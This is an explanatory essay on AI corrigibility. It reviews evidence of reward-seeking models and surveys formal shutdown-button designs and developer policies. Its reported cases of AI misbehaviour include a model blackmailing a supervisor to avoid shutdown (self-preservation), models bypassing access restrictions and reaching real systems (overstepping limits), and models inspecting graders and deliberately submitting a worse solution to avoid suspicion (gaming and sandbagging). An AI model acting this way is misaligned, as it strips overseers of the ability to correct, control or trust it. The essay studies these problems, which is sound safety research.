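Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single training run, mostly on short and simple tasks. They found that none of the alternative explanations they examined, such as later snapshots just being better at absorbing the documents, accounted for the results. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style choice, cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

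Some models try to find out how they are being graded. In the tests Højmark and colleagues designed to detect reward-seeking, o3 snapshots opened grading scripts or searched for the grader in up to a third of attempts. They also cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. This is probably the closest that current models have come to studying an overseer instead of waiting for its feedback. But the overseer in these cases is a computer program, which a model can read with little effort and without hurting anyone.

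### Why training might make this more common

Habits that earn a high score in one kind of task may be useless in another, but working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and explores this with a toy mathematical model. Even if an AI is very unlikely to reason about reward at the start of training, enough variety can make that reasoning dominate by the end. In the toy model, each time the starting probability falls tenfold, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

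If the hypothesis is right, varied training should produce fewer systems with a collection of narrow habits and more that pursue one thing everywhere, as the sixth premise requires. But trying to do what people intend also works across many environments. Reward-seeking does better only where graders reward something other than what people intend, so which strategy training favours should depend on how often that happens. A toy model of which strategies training favours also can't show that any particular AI treats its overseers as something to study.

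Whether a reward-seeker would resist shutdown also depends on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one that cares only about its score on the current training episode. It might cheat, but it would have little reason to resist a shutdown that came after the episode ended. According to the essay, real AIs are unlikely to have such clear-cut motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that these motives could give way to more ambitious ones. If one copy of a model took up a long-term goal, it might pass the goal on to other copies through shared memory.

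Some researchers concluded that o3 at the end of this training was the short-sighted kind, so they found the results less worrying. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who worked on those results replied that the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

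- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

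A fee or a missing token usually means that someone has decided who may have the data. An AI that respected such decisions would have stopped or asked. Claude treated them as obstacles, as we might expect if training on long tasks rewards persistence. This supports the worry that capable models will treat limits set by people the same way. But Yudkowsky's agent studies people closely, whereas Claude seems to have given hardly any thought to the people behind these restrictions. These cases also don't suggest that Claude wanted anything beyond finishing its task.

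More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

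In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the internet connection to a configuration error and reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as bad. These four incidents are weaker evidence of disregard for people, since a model that believes its target is simulated may think it can't harm anyone. The nine runs in the British test are harder to excuse this way.

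In a risk assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", although it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the incidents mostly fit this description. They seem to involve a system going too far to complete its task rather than protecting a goal of its own.

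There are some exceptions. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It blackmailed him to stop the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but it also describes newer cases in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker.

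### Two readings of compliance

Most current models usually do what people tell them, including shutting down when the request is clear. In a 2025 forum debate about why corrigibility is hard, some participants took this as evidence against arguments like Yudkowsky's. Developers trained models on human writing, then on examples and written rules of good behaviour, and got systems that usually accept correction without first solving the theoretical problem. Thorstad similarly suggests that most of the results for the other 12 models in Schlatter's experiment count against widespread resistance to shutdown.

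But Yudkowsky's argument also predicts that an AI will comply as long as resisting would probably get it caught and leave it worse off. Current models run on their developers' computers, under monitoring, and probably couldn't avoid being shut down for long. However often such a model complies, its behavior doesn't show whether it accepts correction or is too weak to refuse it.

This defence would make the argument impossible to test if it applied to everything. But a model that merely tolerates correction should behave differently when it believes it could get away with resisting, and researchers can change that belief. The late snapshot of o3 failed a similar test of honesty, because whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in controlled environments can learn to appear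 safe only in situations that resemble tests. If a model still complied when it believed it could get away with resisting, that would be much better evidence against Yudkowsky's argument than compliance under supervision.

The misbehaviour developers have caught so far doesn't look much like patient calculation. A model that was waiting until it could safely resist would have no reason to give itself away by using a link shortener. This makes it less likely that current models comply only because they are waiting for a chance to resist, but it is much weaker evidence about what more capable models would do.

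One case does look calculated. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model had predicted how its overseers would react and acted to avoid their attention, although it stood to gain only a good result on one task.

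## Designs that give correction a different role

A model that predicts how its overseers will react can use those predictions whether or not it is trying to obey. Designers could instead try to build an agent that accepts correction for some reason other than the information it carries. Any such design can be tested by asking whether the agent still gains by studying its programmers regardless of the harm, by changing what they want or say, or by avoiding their correction. An uninfluenceable learner has no reason to change its programmers but still has reason to study them, and Carey's hard-coded robot obeys its button but looks for ways to avoid it.

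### Paying the agent to accept a press

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which takes away the agent's stake in the button. The designers write one utility function for normal work, U*N*, and another that rewards shutting down properly, U*S*. Then they add a compensating term:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent scores U*N*.
- If someone presses it, the agent scores U*S* + E[U*N* | no press] − E[U*S* | press].

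The compensating term is only a number in the utility function, so nobody has to give the AI anything. Suppose the AI in the valley expects a utility of 85 from normal work and 10 from a clean shutdown. The compensating term is then 75, and the AI expects 85 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without the term, a 50% chance of a press would lower its expected utility to 47.5, and it would gain by blocking the button. With the term, it gains nothing by blocking the button or talking people out of using it, so it won't give up even one point of utility to do either.

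But it won't give up a point to maintain the button either. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would lower the score by 1, the AI scores 84 if it fixes the wire and 85 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire alone. Until someone presses the button, the AI plans as if no one will, so it has no reason to keep equipment it would need only for shutting down, or to make sure its helper machines can be stopped.

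A press can also provide information about the world, and the formula then gives the AI a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose there is an even chance of a storm, and normal work is worth 20 if the storm comes and 100 if it doesn't, so the AI expects 60. If it can alarm the programmers into pressing the button whenever there is a storm, the button will stay unpressed only in good weather. E[U*N* | no press] then rises to 100, and the compensating term raises the value of the stormy case to 100 as well. The AI gains 40 points by manipulating its programmers, even though a storm is just as likely as before.

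The compensating term also leaves the value of information unchanged. In the earlier example, the AI preferred dismantling the programmers to a harmless scan if it counted their deaths as a loss of less than 12, and the term doesn't change that threshold. An indifferent AI wouldn't kill its programmers to protect itself from the button, but it might still kill them to learn its goal with less effort.

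### Planning for both answers

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, repairs some of this. The agent imagines two cases, one in which something outside its control makes the shutdown order arrive and one in which something outside its control prevents the order. It picks the plan with the highest total score across both:

E[U*N* | do(no order)] + E[U*S* | do(order)]

The "do" means the agent treats the order as fixed from outside, even if its own actions might have helped bring it about. Alarming the programmers during a storm now gains it nothing, because the imagined order has no connection with the weather.

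The agent also prepares for shutdown. Suppose a helper machine with no stop function raises the score for normal work from 85 to 87, and the designers subtract 100 if anything is still running after a shutdown order. The unstoppable helper scores 87 − 100 = −13. A helper that stops on command scores 85, so the agent builds that one. But because it imagines that the order simply arrives, it has no reason to make sure people know enough to give it when they should.

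Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compared several such designs in one mathematical framework. They ask that an agent meet three conditions:

- **Obedience.** It shuts down completely whenever a person asks, and so do any agents it has built.
- **Vigilance.** It makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for her.
- **Caution.** Shutting it down never leaves her worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, the agent could make itself indispensable, so that nobody would dare to switch it off.

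They prove that an agent which meets all three conditions does the person no harm on average, but the conditions still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the combined result was good for them.

Both kinds of indifference fail the test. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot can manipulate its user before deciding whether to shut down, and the user is equally likely to want it on or off. Manipulating her raises the chatbot's score for a reason unrelated to shutdown, but it may also keep her from asking for a shutdown she wants. A chatbot with either kind of indifference manipulates her and then obeys whatever she asks. Her average result is −1/4, while an immediate shutdown would have given her 0. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the order, but it gives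 the agent no reason to avoid influencing the order by accident.

The assistance-game agent, which tries to serve the person's unknown preferences, fails differently. In a second example, a person wants one of three things, and the agent can distort her answer so that she names the item after the one she wants. If the agent gains slightly from distorting her answer and believes it knows how the distortion works, it distorts the answer and then decodes it. She gets what she wants if the agent is right. But if she is immune to the distortion, the agent decodes an honest answer and delivers the wrong thing every time. Her average result then falls to about −2/3, whereas an agent that left her alone and obeyed would have earned +2/3 whether or not she was immune.

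Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that meets their conditions. It maximises task performance under strict constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. But to check vigilance and caution, the agent has to know when shutdown would be better for people, which depends on their true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function would have much less need for a shutdown button. As approximations, they suggest having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising actions that are hard to reverse, among other options.

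### A car factory that does not lobby

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built a simulation to find a better compensating term. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying to make people press the button earlier or later.

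Without a compensating term, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. If a single act of lobbying can postpone the press by one and a half steps or more, the press never happens. Holtman could stop the lobbying by adjusting the value of an electric car after the press, but only by setting it to exactly the right number. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

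Holtman's solution makes the agent calculate the balance itself. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the value it could still have earned under the old rules, minus the value it can earn under the new ones. Both values are calculated from the actual state of the world at that moment, so a storm would reduce the amount along with everything else. With this term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, at every level of lobbying power he tried.

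The agent still neglected whatever it would need after the press. In one run, the electric assembly line was going to fail at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. It didn't, and it built nothing after the line failed. In another run, it used resources to improve petrol production just before the press, although it knew exactly when the press would come, and it never used the improvement. Holtman fixed the neglect with a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent working under the new rules could not reach a minimum score. The agent then gave up the car and saved the line.

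Other weaknesses remained:

- If disabling the button happened to raise car production by 1%, the agent was willing to disable it.
- An outsider could bribe the agent with six petrol cars to delete its compensating term. A penalty for changing its own reward function raised the price to 5,006 cars, but Holtman warns that a very large penalty makes an agent overspend on protection against remote risks and give in to threats.
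- A helper that makes only petrol engines never triggers the penalty on petrol cars, so the agent has no direct reason to make sure that it can stop that helper.

Holtman proves that his design works in a broad class of simulated worlds, though not in ones with forces strong enough to break its safety features. This is real progress on the problem of agents avoiding correction. But his agent knows everything about its world from the start, so it has no use for a brain scan. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether a learning agent with the same compensating term would want one.

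### Gaps in the agent's preferences

Thornley's work suggests why these designs need such careful balancing. Besides his theorem about agents that prefer the button unpressed, he showed, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer the button either pressed or unpressed. Compensation has to cancel this preference exactly. Thornley proposes building an agent without this preference, by having it compare outcomes only if they involve the same shutdown time. It prefers a good run to a bad run of the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

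Suppose the AI can leave the button alone or spend 1 point on making a press less likely.

| Plan | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 85 | 50% | 47.5 |
| Interfere | 9 | 84 | 10% | 76.5 |

An ordinary maximiser interferes because interfering has an expected value of 76.5, compared with 47.5 for not interfering. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Interfering is worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent rejects it. The agent ignores the change in the odds because it only swaps short runs for long ones.

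This protects the button as long as interfering leaves the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time. It doesn't cover cases where one plan is better for short runs and another is better for long runs. Investigating the programmers is such a case, because a scan takes effort straight away and helps only if the agent is still running later. In these cases Thornley would let the agent maximise expected utility as usual, so it might scan its programmers, or do something worse to them, for the same reasons as before. The agent also has no particular reason to make its helpers easy to stop unless people instruct it to.

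Benavoli and colleagues also combine incomplete preferences with uncertainty, but in their design the incomplete preferences belong to the person, who may be unable to rank two options. Developers usually train language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them reply that the answers can't be compared. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick differently on different days. Her choices then look like mistakes to the AI, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting her say "I can't choose" removes that false evidence against her judgement. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if people do make mistakes, an AI will stay under their supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about their preferences instead of relying on a single best guess.

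A fixed bonus for shutting down cannot work. Suppose carrying on is worth 25 points more than stopping. A 20-point bonus for being off is too small to make the AI ever stop, while a 30-point bonus makes it stop even when people want it to keep working. The bonus therefore has to depend on what people have just said, and it must also have the absolute priority over the task that was described earlier.

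They suggest that designers could rank instructions the same way, placing the operator's system prompt above instructions from users. Labels alone don't produce such a ranking. In Schlatter's shutdown experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

### Putting deference first

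An AI that must obey every shutdown order can still gain by making sure that nobody gives one. Nayebi tries to prevent this with five separate utility functions, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The AI scores +1 for waiting for a person's decision, and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points if its action changes the chance that the off switch works.
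3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
5. **The task.** It scores between −B and B for doing its job.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α1 to α5 in descending order. Nayebi's first theorem requires gaps between them:

- α1 > α3 + ½α4 + B × α5
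- α3 > ½α4 + B × α5
- α4 > (2B / *c*) × α5, where *c* is the smallest loss of caution that the AI can incur without being perfectly cautious

Let B be 10 and *c* be 0.5. The weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions. If the AI acts without asking, it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points on deference. The most it could gain is 84 on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 20 on the task, or 145 in total. So it always asks, however sure it is that it knows better. This works only because the task score is limited, since no finite weight on deference could always outweigh an unlimited task score.

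The theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game in which each side may know things the other doesn't. The best policy is always to wait for the person, leave the switch working, tell the truth, act as cautiously as possible, and only then do the task well. This result holds even if the person often errs, because the reason for waiting doesn't depend on how good her decisions are. But in the example with the two versions of an operating system, an AI that always asks gets an average payoff of 1, while the best plan gets 1.75.

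Obedience by itself doesn't guarantee a good result, since an AI may obey a foolish order. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that they order a shutdown whenever they expect it to be better, and that an immediate shutdown is safe.

Real systems would learn these utility functions imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure in one round is at most a constant times the total error, which is the shortfall in the AI's planning plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. With the weights above, the constant is about 3. A total error of 0.01 allows failures up to 3% of the time, and above about 0.33 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, so designers would want much wider gaps. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but also proves that no general method can decide whether an AI modified by an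 attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

This is the best answer so far to the question of avoiding correction, because the AI's confidence in its own judgement no longer matters. The other two questions are harder. The AI can't lie, but it may choose which true things to mention, and the task gives it a reason to mention the ones that win approval. The measure of access to the switch depends on whether the switch would work if a person used it, which could remain true when no one is left to use it. In the one-round game, the AI needs permission for any action, including taking someone apart. Over a longer period, the programmers' safety would depend on whether the goals used to measure caution include some that require living people.

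### Correctability as the only goal

Ranked utilities still leave the AI with a task that conflicts with deference. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the conflict by making correctability the AI's only goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe an AI whose sole aim is to empower a particular person or group, the principal, to understand, correct and control it. If the principal asks it to maximise a company's profits, it asks about the time frame and the acceptable methods, and makes sure she can change or cancel the order. It protects itself only as one might look after someone else's tool, and stops when she tells it to shut down.

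Such an AI has a strong reason not to dismantle its principal, because a dead principal can't correct anything. Her survival no longer depends on how the AI values her life or on how much more it could learn from her. Potham and Harms also hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself, since an AI that wants to be correctable has a reason to help its principal find the ways it falls short of being correctable.

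In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the AI finds a refrigerator door open. The principal may have left it open on purpose, but she can warm the food up later and can't unspoil it, so the AI closes the door and tells her. In another, she orders the AI to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and it offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the AI is pursuing something other than her control over it. They accept that principals would need training and legal liability, and they suggest technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal says. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's goal, or the principal's control would no longer be its only goal.

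The most difficult problem for this design is that the AI could change how its principal behaves. Suppose she corrects 90% of the AI's mistakes when she works normal hours and 99% when she never leaves her desk. An AI that maximised this figure would have a reason to discourage her from taking holidays, or to make her more anxious about its flaws, in order to remain under her control. Potham and Harms rule out manipulation, but somebody still has to define it in a way that separates it from teaching and advice, which also change what people think.

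One suggestion is that each instruction authorise a certain amount of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" would permit more than a request for coffee. Harms thinks something like this might work, but worries that an AI could misuse the influence it is allowed. He imagines a propagandist who rewards AIs for brainwashing their principals into holding certain values. The AI must not use the permission it got for a philosophy lesson to make a deal with the propagandist.

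This AI also has reason to protect one goal, its own corrigibility. Potham and Harms say that it would not defend its objectives "beyond maintaining corrigibility to the principal". If the designers have defined corrigibility slightly wrongly, the AI may defend the wrong definition, just as a value learner defends a faulty meta-utility function. It is hard to say how likely this is in practice, because the proposal has had so little testing. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

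### An agent that doubts its own formula

Yudkowsky's own proposal addresses that kind of error directly. On Arbital he describes an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers think about it. They believe that it is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that they need to monitor and correct it. The agent should agree, and should distrust even its own calculation of what their correction would achieve. It must accept that the formula linking its utility function to the programmers may be wrong in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

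One way to develop the idea is to have the AI imagine that it is prone to various errors and is building an AI of its own. It would then behave the way it would want that second AI to behave. Yudkowsky hopes that corrigibility has a simple core of this kind. Human values are complicated and specific to humans, but aliens who built an AI might want the same sort of humility from it.

Ordinary probabilities don't capture this humility. Suppose the AI gives a probability *w* to its formula being wrong. Staying on is worth 85 if the formula is right and 0 if it is wrong, while shutting down is worth 60, the score people would get without the AI. The expected value of staying on is 85 × (1 − *w*), which is less than 60 when *w* is above about 29%. If *w* is always above that threshold, the AI shuts itself down as soon as anyone starts it, which makes it useless, and if *w* is always below it,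 the AI never accepts a shutdown.

So *w* has to rise above 29% when the programmers reach for the button, and stay there. But an AI that sees them do this will update its beliefs, revise its plans, and then expect the revised plans to work. Arbital identifies this as the fundamental obstacle. Decision-making systems generally treat acting on their current beliefs as good, and acting on all the available evidence as best. The AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will still be wrong after it accounts for its own errors, and that the decision to shut down is the only exception.

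Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. Death has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one, and Death predicts people's decisions extremely well, including how they respond to this warning. Once the man decides to stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus, so he should leave for Aleppo, but deciding to leave gives him the same reason to stay.

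An AI in the same position would believe that whichever goal it settles on will be the wrong one. Unlike the man, it has a way out, which is to shut down. Suppose the wrong goal is worth 0, the right one 100 and shutdown 60. Decision theories disagree about what it should do:

- **Evidential decision theory** values an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Pursuing timber is then worth 0, and so is pursuing wildlife, so the AI shuts down.
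- **Causal decision theory** counts only what the action would bring about. While the AI leans towards timber, it believes that wildlife is right, so switching to wildlife seems worth 100. Once it leans towards wildlife, timber looks better.

The analogy shows that a reasoner can coherently expect all its own choices to go wrong, but not how to give an AI that expectation. The man in Damascus believes the warning because Death is a good predictor, while programmers reaching for a button are fallible people whom a capable AI may understand better than they understand themselves. Arbital suggests that a solution may need either a much broader space of possible "true" preferences or a carefully structured belief by the AI in its own flaws. Nobody has written down either in a form that would persist as the AI updates its beliefs, and it isn't clear that any existing decision theory would provide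 the required reasoning.

### What two developers ask of their models

AI companies describe the attitude they want in ordinary language and train their models to adopt it, without waiting for a formal solution. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

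The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section covers what else a model should consider, including past conversations, memories and other evidence of people's intentions and preferences. This part resembles value learning and, on its own, would raise the same problem, because a model with enough other evidence might not need the instructions.

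OpenAI also sets limits that don't depend on how well a model understands people. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) on a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. The hard case is a model that has high confidence in its estimate of what its users want and receives an order to stop. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

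In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree with a correction and object openly, but it should not resist by deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic doesn't want this commitment to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement, because even if Claude were right to be confident, people would have no reliable way to check.

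A Claude model that followed the constitution would have no reason to stop deferring once it was fully updated, because its deference never depended on a lack of information. This is almost the reverse of naive corrigibility, in which the AI accepts correction because it is unsure. OpenAI's principle could work like the constitution if models treat oversight as a fixed limit rather than as more evidence about what people want.

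Neither document guarantees that a model will behave as described. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. The theoretical designs assume that the AI has the utility function its designers wrote, whereas a company has to train a model to follow the policy and hope that the training carries over to new situations.

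In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to study how well trained behaviour carries over to new situations. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training a model on cases that resembled the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Similarly, a developer who both trained and tested a model on shutdown buttons could overestimate how well it would accept correction in other situations. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may work better than training only on examples of it, but it could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

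Yudkowsky worries most that an AI may seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reach different conclusions when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. This is also the hardest situation to test. He therefore wants designers to rely first on specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI does not want to remove and a preference for cautious plans, and to treat a general attitude of humility, even a well-trained one, as a second line of defence.
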